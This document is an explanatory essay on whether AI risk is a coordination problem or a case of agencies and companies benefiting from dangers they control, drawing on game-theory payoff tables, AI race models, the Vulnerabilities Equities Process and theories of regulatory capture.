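# Is AI Risk a Coordination Problem, or Do Some Actors Prefer AI Threats They Can Control?

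## What it means to say that an actor prefers a threat it can control

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computer networks and also helps defend American ones. In April 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model with a strong ability to find software flaws. For each flaw such a model finds, an agency like the NSA has to choose between using it in an attack and getting it fixed for everyone.

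Most accounts of AI risk treat it as a coordination problem, in which all actors would be better off if all held back, but none will hold back alone. These accounts assume that nobody wants the danger. The software flaw fits this assumption badly, because an agency that keeps a flaw open may well want it open. A rival view holds that some agencies and companies gain from a controlled threat, meaning a dangerous AI capability, or a level of AI harm, that an actor believes it can limit, direct or profit from. Such actors would resist comprehensive mitigation, meaning measures that reduce a danger for everyone, including by taking the capability away from the actor that holds it. A third, less suspicious explanation is that actors have weighed the risk and think it worth taking. All three views predict racing, secrecy and opposition to rules, so observing these behaviors does little to show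 which view is right.

### Who decides what

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, decide what to train, when to release it and who gets access. Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, saying the model's offensive abilities were too dangerous for a wider release.

When a security agency finds a software flaw, it can report the flaw or keep it for its own use. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. The US government chooses between reporting and keeping flaws through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means interests, which a White House post from Donald Trump's first term sorted into four groups: defensive; commercial; international partnership; and intelligence, law enforcement and operations combined. An agency that wants a flaw fixed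 can now also use Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says the clearinghouse checks AI-found flaws and speeds fixes to software vendors and operators.

Armed forces decide which systems to buy and on what terms. For example, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its Claude model available for "all lawful purposes", but the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. Regulators can require tests, forbid uses and write exemptions, within the powers legislators have given them. Funders (foundations, governments and developers) decide which safety research gets done.

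Almost all of these actors are divided internally. Axios found some defence officials who thought Anthropic untrustworthy and others in the administration who simply wanted the dispute to end so they could use its tools. To say that "the Pentagon prefers" something is therefore shorthand for the preference of whichever group prevailed.

### Three games

Game theory describes a situation like this by listing what each actor can do and how each ranks the results. Here the two actors, A and B, could be companies or states, and each can either hold back or race. In the tables, 4 is an actor's best result and 1 is its worst, and A's number comes first.

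The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B has the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, when they could each have had 3 by holding back. Promises do not help, because A gains by racing even if it trusts B completely. A binding limit, meaning a restriction that applies to every relevant actor and is verified and enforced, helps because it prevents both from racing. Both have reason to sign, since each would get 3 instead of 2.

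If the only change is that each actor prefers shared restraint to racing alone, the result is a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who eat well if they all keep to their posts around a stag, but badly if one runs off after a rabbit.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A races only out of fear that B will. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the condition under which an actor holds back. The expected value of holding back, given the chance *p* that the other side does too, must exceed the expected value of racing. If one treats the ranks as real amounts, A holds back when 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) is greater than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is true for any *p* above one half. Mutual assurance is therefore enough without penalties, and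 open inspections or published training plans could provide it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, no value of *p* satisfies the condition, because racing is better by 1 even when B is certain to hold back.

Both games count as coordination problems in the broad sense used here. Askell and her colleagues deliberately define "collective action problem" just as broadly. The older definition they start from requires that each party gain by defecting regardless of what others do. They loosen this to "given what we expect others will do", so their definition includes the stag hunt.

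Now let B keep its ranking from the prisoner's dilemma, and let A rank shared racing above shared restraint:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Both actors still race. But a binding limit would now lower A's payoff from 3 to 2, so A refuses it, or signs and then works to weaken it. Assuring A that B will hold back doesn't help either, because A would then race and get 4. This is a conflict of interest, in which at least one actor would be worse off under shared restraint even if everyone kept to it. The political scientist Kenneth Oye calls it an asymmetric game of Deadlock. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), he argues that the word "cooperation" does not apply when even one party prefers the shared race, because no joint policy leaves both sides better off.

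Two ways out remain. A legislature can impose a limit on a company that does not want it, though no such body stands over the great powers. Or B can pay. Askell and colleagues point out that if restraint creates more value in total than racing does, the party that gains from it can compensate the party that loses, provided that the two can strike such a bargain. (Ranks cannot show whether the total is larger. For that one needs real amounts.)

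A prisoner's dilemma and a conflict of interest look the same from outside, because in both cases two actors race. Oye repeats his colleague Harrison Wagner's advice that an analyst who sees conflict should consider Deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realize a shared interest. Writers on AI often start with the shared interest instead. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on game theory, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival over autonomous strike drones, and classes it as a prisoner's dilemma. That classification is correct because, in the scenario's text, both sides prefer a verified limit to an arms race. A minister facing the same rival and the same drones could be in Deadlock if he thought his own drone industry would win the arms race.

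That is a general weakness of the method. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, complains that most of the work in such theories goes into arguing about what the preferences are, and that the theory gives no guidance on this. The tables help us work out what follows from a preference, but we still need evidence that the actor holds it.

### When both want a deal but not the same one

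Fearon's second objection is that real negotiations seldom match any single payoff table, because there are nearly always many ways to write an agreement and the parties rank them differently. Suppose the leading AI company prefers a cap at today's level of capability, which would freeze its lead, and its closest rival prefers a somewhat higher cap, which would let it catch up. Both companies would rather have either cap than no cap, but they may still fail to agree on which one.

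Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* models this with two friends who would each rather attend a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Once they agree on a concert, neither gains by backing out, so the agreement enforces itself. Fearon thinks few international agreements work this way. In his model, states first bargain over terms and then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over keeping to them. The longer the parties expect to live with an agreement, the easier it is to enforce, but the more reason each has to hold out for better terms.

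If an actor rejects one draft, that is therefore weak evidence of a conflict of interest. The evidence is stronger if the actor rejects every draft, including those that favour it.

### The question that separates the views

An actor in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would accept a limit that verifiably bound everyone. An actor that gains from a threat it controls would refuse such a limit, and so would an actor that thinks the risk is worth taking.

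The word "verifiably" matters in that question because an actor that rejects a limit for fear that rivals will cheat is behaving as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. Nobody has yet offered a frontier developer or an intelligence agency a limit with perfect inspection, so an actor that refuses a limit can nearly always use this excuse, and sometimes it is true.

An actor that trusts the inspections may still refuse the limit to protect a private gain. This usually involves an externality, a harm from the actor's choice that falls on others. The tables above include only A and B, but a result that both players like can badly hurt people outside the tables. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the case of a company that decides alone how to handle a model like Mythos and misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, which harms people who had no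 say in the decision. An actor can agree with its critics about the size of such a danger and still refuse the limit, because it collects the gains and bears little of the harm.

An actor may also estimate the risk differently from others. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show that a small difference can change which outcome an actor prefers. In each round, players choose between safe and unsafe development. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, and two who never do can expect 68, before accounting for the chance that unsafe play ends in ruin. If that chance is 10%, the expected payoff from unsafe play falls to about 61, which is still better than shared restraint. If it is 20%, the payoff falls to about 54, and shared restraint is better. The break-even point is near 13%. Two equally selfish people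 would therefore disagree about whether to accept a binding limit if one believed the chance was 10% and the other 20%.

These readings are hard to tell apart. The natural method is revealed preference, which infers what an actor wants from the sacrifices it makes rather than from its statements. By this standard, Anthropic's exclusions are some evidence of what it wants, since the Pentagon moved to cut the company off over them, whereas a speech in favour of safety risks almost nothing. But a choice reflects both what an actor wants and what it believes, so separating the two requires evidence of its beliefs, such as internal risk assessments or the precautions it pays for on its own behalf. An actor that refused because it thought the risk was small should also move when the evidence of danger grows, while one that was protecting a gain has much less reason to.

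A "yes" also needs checking, because a company may welcome a limit that hurts smaller rivals more than itself. Such a limit can result from regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that critics of recent calls to slow AI development say government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. So the limit in the question has to make the actor give up something it would otherwise keep.

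### Benefiting, acting, intending

The claim that an actor wants a threat to continue can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence for the mildest meaning to support the harshest.

An actor benefits from a threat if it is better off with the threat than it would be without it. The evidence is found in budgets, revenue and legal powers. For example, a firm that sells protection against AI-assisted hacking earns more as the hacking gets worse, but that doesn't show that the firm contributes to the hacking.

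Showing that an actor acts to keep a threat requires an identifiable decision, such as withholding a flaw from the software's maker, lobbying against a rule or obtaining an exemption. It also requires grounds for thinking that the danger would otherwise have shrunk. If the rule would have failed anyway, or would not have worked, the lobbying did little to preserve the danger. Meeting both conditions still does not establish motive. A company may fight a testing requirement because the tests are slow, in which case the danger persists as a side effect.

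An actor intends to keep a threat when it chooses an action because that action will let the threat survive. Showing this requires evidence of the actor's reasons, such as internal documents, testimony, the written purpose of a procedure, or a pattern of rejecting options that would have removed the danger and met the actor's other needs just as well. Such evidence is rare, especially for secret agencies.

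The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is an exception, because part of its purpose is to decide whether to keep software flaws secret. When officials use it to keep a zero-day for an intelligence operation, the agency benefits from the flaw, acts to keep it, and intends it to stay open. But that intention covers only the one flaw. The officials may not want software in general to be weak, and they may foresee and regret that a criminal could find the same flaw in a hospital's network. Critics therefore can't conclude from the decision to keep one flaw that officials want an insecure internet. Officials who reply that they never wanted anyone hurt are defending their intentions, which doesn't answer a complaint about the act of keeping the flaw.

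### Control is a belief

A threat counts as controlled here if the actor *believes* it can limit, direct or profit from the threat. That belief may be false. In the earlier table, A ranks shared racing above shared restraint, perhaps because it expects to stay ahead and contain any accident. If it is wrong, its real interests may be those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, in which case it is refusing a limit that would have served it.

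Askell and colleagues argue that companies may spend too little on reducing risk because they are overconfident that their system is safe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two powers that either race towards superintelligence or pause. They stress that governments act on how much harm they think losing control would cause, whatever the true harm. If governments expect enough harm, pausing is in each state's own interest. An actor that underestimates the risk needs convincing more than compensating, so it is useful to know which kind of actor one is dealing with.

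There are already grounds for doubting that an actor can control AI that finds software flaws. Schneier on Security reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models, although reproducing a known finding is easier than making it. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best open-source models, which anyone can run, less than a year behind the frontier. An agency that keeps a flaw secret because it assumes no one else can find it is relying on a lead of about that length. Its own side is exposed as well. In 2026, iTnews reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, although it was unclear whether an attacker could have exploited them immediately.

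## The view that everyone wants less risk but competition stops them

Nate Sharpe takes the coordination view in his post *What if we just didn't build AGI?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the smartest humans at nearly everything. Sharpe thinks everyone might privately admit that rushing to build it without safety guarantees is mad, but no one wants to be the first to call for caution while the rest press on. He blames competition, money, military advantage, and a habit of seeing technological progress as inevitable and good.

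Only some of the risk from AI is a coordination problem. A company with no competitors would still want the money, and its engineers might still find the project irresistible. Strictly, the view applies only to the risk that competition adds and that none of the competitors wants.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of such a race, which much of the later work cites. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

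A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. μ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, a team can overtake a more skilful rival by skipping a few precautions.

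Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real position of AI researchers, who know their budgets but not how hard the problem is. All teams then face the same choice, so we can look for a single safety level *s* that no team wants to change alone (a Nash equilibrium). Imagine one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at *s*.

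- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. With two teams, this is the chance that the rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams cut precautions while the gain is larger and add them while the loss is larger, so they stop where *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*). Safety cannot go above 1, so the full answer is *s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*)), which matches the paper's result. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

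With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, a team gains only by winning safely, so its expected payoff is *s*/*n*:

| Teams | Safety level | Chance of disaster | Each team's payoff | Payoff if all chose full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.2 |

If every team adopted full safety, all would slow down equally and each would keep the same chance of winning. Each team's payoff would double in a two-team race and rise fivefold in a five-team race. But a team that went to full safety alone, against one rival whose safety stayed at 0.5, would win only one race in eight, and its payoff would drop from 0.25 to 0.125. An unenforced agreement would also fail, because a team whose rival kept to full safety could raise its own payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54 by quietly cutting its safety to about 0.82.

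If enmity (*e*) is 0, teams gain nothing from cutting corners and still bear the loss, so none do. With two teams and μ = 1, any enmity up to 0.5 still produces full safety, although with five teams the limit falls to 0.2.

Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the paper's formulas put the chance of disaster at one half if neither team knows any capabilities, and at two thirds if each team knows only its own or if both teams know both. When both are known, the leader cuts its safety just enough that the runner-up doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake, which means cutting a lot if the two are close in capability.

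The model proves nothing about what real teams want, because it assumes that they share a preference for safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) writes out the expected payoff for the version in which all capabilities are public. That payoff is the expected level of safety times a constant, so every team, averaging over the random draw of capabilities, wants more safety all round. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Even when enmity is exactly 1, a team that knows it is behind has no reason to sign a safety agreement, because it gets nothing whether or not there is one.

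### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Being first to market is valuable in medicine too, but Askell and colleagues argue that drug makers don't skimp on safety in the same way because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for much of the harm they do. AI companies face weaker pressure from all three. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, many harms fall on people who never bought it, the damage from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay, and a company that dislikes a national rule can move to another country.

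The argument also depends on companies wanting a better outcome than the race gives them. Askell and her co-authors say they believe many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to the social optimum. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote this, so they were well placed to know but not neutral.

They list five factors that make a company readier to hold back:

- high trust: it expects the other company to hold back too;
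- shared upside: mutual restraint pays well;
- low exposure: being the only one to hold back costs little;
- low advantage: racing while the other holds back gains little;
- shared downside: a mutual race is bad for both.

The last four change the payoffs, which determine how much trust a company needs before holding back makes sense. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, no level of trust is enough. If fines reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a company does better by holding back when it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above two thirds. If loyal customers also raise the payoff for holding back alone from 1 to 1.5, that threshold falls to one half.

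Askell and colleagues think a one-shot game of this kind makes the problem look worse than it is, because real companies interact repeatedly and can reward restraint or retaliate. But they add that closely matched companies have more to gain by cheating, and that if AI progress came in a single large jump, there might be no later round in which to punish cheaters.

### Two countries, or many companies

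*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to two countries. Each chooses either baseline development or accelerated development, which gives less attention to risk. One country will build AGI first and receive *A*, and the other will receive *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents catastrophic risk.

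When its rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint holds once both countries expect it. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 20, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10 and a stag hunt if *c* is 30.

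Either way, a mutual race leaves each country worse off by *c*, so both would sign a binding limit. But this assumes the two countries are identical, a limitation Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one country would win 70% of all-out races but only half of the slow ones. If *c* is 10, its expected payoff is 66 from a mutual race and 60 from mutual restraint. It would therefore refuse the limit, so a modest, believable lead is enough to turn RAND's dilemma into a conflict of interest.

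In a second version, the race runs for many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably still far off and if countries benefit more in the meantime from steady development than from a mutual rush. A country that cheats loses those benefits because its rival responds by accelerating permanently. This threat deters cheating only if the rival can detect it.

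*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies instead of countries. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but slows the company down. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely.

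Once the number of companies passes a critical point, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Wioletta Dziuda explains in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies in this position may sincerely want rules for the whole industry, because these would relieve the pressure to keep up. That could explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, although an established company hoping to burden smaller rivals would ask for it too.

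A company acting alone can achieve more in the Chicago model than a country can in RAND's. If the company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, a country that holds back alone falls behind. One reason for the difference is that RAND's countries have only two speeds, whereas a company in the Chicago model can also choose speeds in between.

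There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested the predictions that players would choose safety more often when the maximum risk of a setback was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction, and players behaved much the same whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. A later analysis of the data found that an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round, and that players who fell behind took more risks. This fits the coordination view, but the pattern was found after the planned tests failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how the same people would have behaved without one.

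### Each actor counts only the risk it adds

These models rest on a simpler argument, which one commenter made to Matthew Barnett in the discussion of Sharpe's post. Barnett thinks private and social interests in AI development are closely aligned. The commenter argued that an actor deciding whether to race considers only the risk it would add to what its competitors are already creating, not the whole risk to the world.

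In an example with invented numbers, two companies can each race or hold back. Each company that races adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both would lose 100, so it lowers each company's expected payoff by 2. A company that takes the lead gains 3, and its rival loses 3. If only one company races, it gains 1 overall and its rival loses 5. If both race, neither takes the lead and each loses 4. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though neither would lose anything if both held back.

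The commenter thinks most AI companies and governments would not want an indefinite worldwide ban even if everyone else kept to it, because they expect AI to do more good than harm. The commenter, who puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more, wouldn't want a permanent ban either. But the commenter also thinks most company leaders who really expect to build AGI would take an extra year or two for safety testing as they came close, if no competitor could overtake them. So the same people can face a coordination problem over a pause and have no interest in a ban. The prediction about leaders is a judgement about their character, and nobody has been able to test it.

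*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players choosing when to deploy AGI, with a catastrophe that enters everyone's payoff in the same way. The catastrophe therefore cancels out of each player's decision about timing, and making it worse doesn't slow the race. In RAND's model, by contrast, a severe enough catastrophe can make restraint stable. The models differ on whether one actor's restraint can prevent the damage. Even in RAND's model, the damage cancels out when the rival is accelerating anyway. The prospect of catastrophe deters a country only when its rival is holding back, so fear of disaster helps mainly between rivals who already trust each other somewhat.

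Some on this side dispute that racing is individually rational. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that making AI do what its builders intend would remove only one of several dangers, since people could still misuse it and humans could still gradually lose control. The winner would face those dangers too, so the paper concludes that racing is in no one's self-interest and that seeking international cooperation is the better choice. If that is right, the racers are making a mistake, and persuading them of this might accomplish more than treaties.

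In the invented example, an agreement that saved each of the two companies 4 could still leave the risk far too high for the public, because neither company counted the harm to outsiders.

### If only a few people have to agree

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the blog AI Impacts, questions whether coordination is as hard as people say. Sam Altman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic) are among those who call AI a huge and imminent danger but seem to be giving in to the race. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if those four talked and decided on one. They would also need China's leader, but she sees no reason to assume that he is beyond persuasion or has nothing to gain. The four are rich, clever and well connected, and they don't seem to her to be trying very hard.

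The best reply starts with the race model, in which just two teams can produce a 50% chance of disaster. A small group can talk more easily, but its members are still tempted to cheat. The four men also don't control everyone who matters. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belong to the industry's safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, and none of the four runs any of these companies. A pause that left out other capable developers would let them take the lead. Between states, one side might secretly resume work and be too far ahead by the time the other noticed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes as a spokesman for the race, called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

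This explains why an attempt to negotiate a pause might fail, but not why there has been so little visible attempt. Drafting terms and putting them to a rival takes little effort compared with the danger these leaders describe, and endorsing a slower pace, as some of them did later in 2026, is easier still. Either they think an attempt would be hopeless or they want a pause less than their warnings suggest. Grace's objection is strong because the coordination view depends on the first explanation, which the leaders could show to be true by making an offer.

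### What the remedies take for granted

Most of this work points to verification as the remedy. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to, so reliable inspection would at least prevent needless races. Inspection is enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation schemes in the American nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

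In the race model, teams that know who is ahead take more risks, so a good inspection scheme would disclose each team's precautions and as little as possible about its capabilities. This is hard in practice because, as Armstrong and colleagues also note, secrecy makes trust harder to build.

Joint testing requires less of a company than accepting a limit would. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes companies running safety tests together, telling each other about accidents and near misses, and sharing computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a pilot evaluation exercise in 2025. To take part, a company only has to want to know about flaws in its models, which it would want for commercial reasons anyway. It can still race as fast as before, so joining is little evidence of whether it would accept a limit.

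Felstead also lists an agreement to pause if a model crosses a set danger threshold. Antitrust law is an obstacle to this, because it stops competitors from agreeing to restrict output or divide up markets, and a joint pause can look a lot like restricting output. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. Felstead proposes such guidance, along with legislation modelled on existing arrangements for joint research and information sharing. He admits that the fear of prosecution may be exaggerated but thinks it can still deter companies. This remedy assumes that companies already want to agree and that the law stops them. If regulators cleared a joint pause and no company signed up, the law could no longer explain the lack of an agreement. Allowing joint pauses also carries a risk, since companies that wanted only to compete less and charge more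 would welcome the permission too.

Side payments require the least agreement about what everyone wants. One form is a windfall clause, a promise made before the race to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose the winner of the two-team race with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 must give a third of the prize to the loser. Winning safely is then worth two thirds and losing to a safe rival is worth one third, so both teams choose full safety. A large enough payment could even persuade the stronger country in the altered RAND example not to race, although it gains 6 from a mutual race while its rival loses 26. But the weaker country has to be able to pay, and the stronger one has to want something that money can buy. A government that races because it cannot tolerate its rival controlling AGI might refuse any payment.

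## The view that some agencies and companies gain from dangers they control

A government may refuse any payment to give up a dangerous capability because it wants the capability for its own use. It would still want it even if every rival gave theirs up, so competition explains little about the refusal. Most of the theory behind this view is older than modern AI. Economists developed it by studying trucks, oil and nuclear power, and the sociologist Charles Tilly by studying the kings of early modern Europe.

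### Agencies that need the weakness

An agency that spies by breaking into computers needs security flaws, but its government also wants hospitals and power grids to be secure. These often run the same software as the agency's targets, so fixing a flaw protects the targets too. This gives the agency a lasting reason to leave some flaws open, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists because agencies do keep some of them secret. The reason doesn't depend on a race, because the NSA would still want to read foreign governments' messages even if all foreign agencies gave up hacking.

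*Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this reasoning from software flaws to AI models. It appeared in November, when three large American developers were starting to offer AI services to the US military. The author doesn't expect a Manhattan Project for AI, because too much of the work already happens in the open. The author sees a likelier model in late twentieth-century cryptography, when the NSA kept its own advances secret and used whatever academics and companies published. The post compares this to the one-way mirror in an interrogation room, because the military can see public research while keeping its own hidden.

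Developers make models safe by training a base model, which has both useful and dangerous abilities, and then training it further so that some kinds of answer become more likely and others less. The developer chooses which answers to encourage, and could use the same methods to reward a model for designing cyberweapons or writing plausible propaganda. The post calls the result an "anti-aligned" model. Armed forces would want such models because abilities that are harmful in a public chatbot can be useful in a weapon. They would also fear that a rival might build one first. The author therefore expects developers to make these models once they can do so in secret, and expects the best secret model to be at least as capable as the best public one, because secret developers can use every public advance.

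In an August 2025 update, the author noted that the US military had since signed deals with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that Chinese developers had caught up or nearly caught up. The author now expected the same thing to happen in both the US and China.

The technical step is plausible, although training a model to comply with a request for a weapon does not make it good at designing one. The claim that secret models at least match public ones is weaker. It holds only if the armed forces can get the best models and alter them, and the author knew of no public sign that companies were handing over their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An armed force that merely rents a model needs the company's consent, which Anthropic withheld when the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes". That dispute was public, and Axios reported that the NSA was using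 Mythos Preview. Both episodes support the claim that security agencies want powerful models that the public can't have, but they also suggest that the public can see more of what those agencies do than the post assumes.

The post gives two reasons why armed forces would want anti-aligned models. If they want them because China might get them first, a verified ban on both sides would remove that reason, and the situation is a coordination problem. If they want them for what the models can do to any opponent, armed or not, a ban would deprive them of something they would like to keep.

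### Budgets and protection rackets

An agency can gain from a danger without using it. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen proposed that the heads of government bureaus want large budgets and often get them because they know what their work costs and the legislature does not. A bureau can offer an entire programme for a single total budget, and the legislature will accept as long as the programme seems worth at least its price.

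Suppose that an extra unit of protection is worth 10 to the legislature at the start, that this value falls by 1 with each unit bought, and that every unit costs 6. A legislature that knows the costs would buy 4 units, where one more is worth only what it costs, and spend 24. If the legislature doesn't know the costs and the bureau can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the bureau can get 8 units and a budget of 48, at which point the total value only just covers the total cost. If a scare raises the starting value to 11, the legislature that knows the costs would spend 6 more, or 30. The bureau's budget would rise by 12, to 60, so the bureau gains twice as much from the scare as it would if the legislature knew the costs.

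The budget in this example depends on how large the legislature thinks the danger is. Political scientists call it threat inflation when officials push that estimate above what the evidence supports. A common example is the US government's claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Investigators later found no stockpiles, so there was no real danger to preserve. Wanting a larger budget therefore gives an agency a reason to exaggerate threats, but not necessarily a reason to preserve them. It can even favour mitigation, since an agency that repairs software also gets more money when people fear hackers. But such an agency has reason to dislike a repair so complete that nobody needs the agency any more.

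Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argues that many governments operate much as racketeers do, because they "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" threats of war and tax people for protection. He defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. A legitimate protector also charges for protection, but has little control over whether the danger appears.

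By this definition, an agency that keeps a flaw secret while taxpayers fund the defence against hackers falls somewhere in between. It did not write the faulty code, but it could have had it fixed. The same test applies to a developer whose model finds flaws and who also sells help in fixing them. If smaller public models can find the same flaws, as Aisle's replications suggest, the danger would exist without the developer, so the developer looks more like a legitimate protector.

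Tilly takes his economics from Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. If a prince can hold off his enemies and keep order for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes, he keeps 25 million as tribute. A merchant who pays 10 pounds for protection, while foreign competitors pay 15 to their own princes, has a 5-pound advantage over them and a reason to support the prince. The 40 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview may have a similar advantage, since they can find and fix their own flaws before their competitors can. Lane also thought the outcome depends on who in effect owns the government. Citizens would keep the cost of protection down, whereas managers who ran the government for themselves would push it up by raising their own wages, which is close to how Niskanen describes a bureau.

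Tilly admits that his essay offers "no evidence worthy of the name". His history also gives reason to doubt that there was a plan. The rulers he describes fought to beat their rivals and built up tax systems and credit to pay for their wars. National states grew out of this, though the rulers neither intended nor foresaw them. Security agencies could likewise end up maintaining a dangerous world through many decisions that each had some other purpose.

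### Rules that keep rivals out

A company can gain from a danger when governments write rules to contain it. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He thought they wanted barriers against newcomers more than cash. By his estimate, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner.

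Stigler's most relevant evidence is about limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. The limits had a public purpose, because trucks damage roads, but trucks also take freight from railways. He found that the limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks could hardly compete. The link with good roads was weak for six-wheeled trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Serving a second station does not make a truck do more damage to the road, so protecting roads does not explain the lower limit.

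Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes the alliance that usually wins public support for such a rule. Baptists want bars to close on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers want the same law because drinkers will then buy from them. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he expected companies to fight costly rules, but he found that some were afraid he would get rid of the rules.

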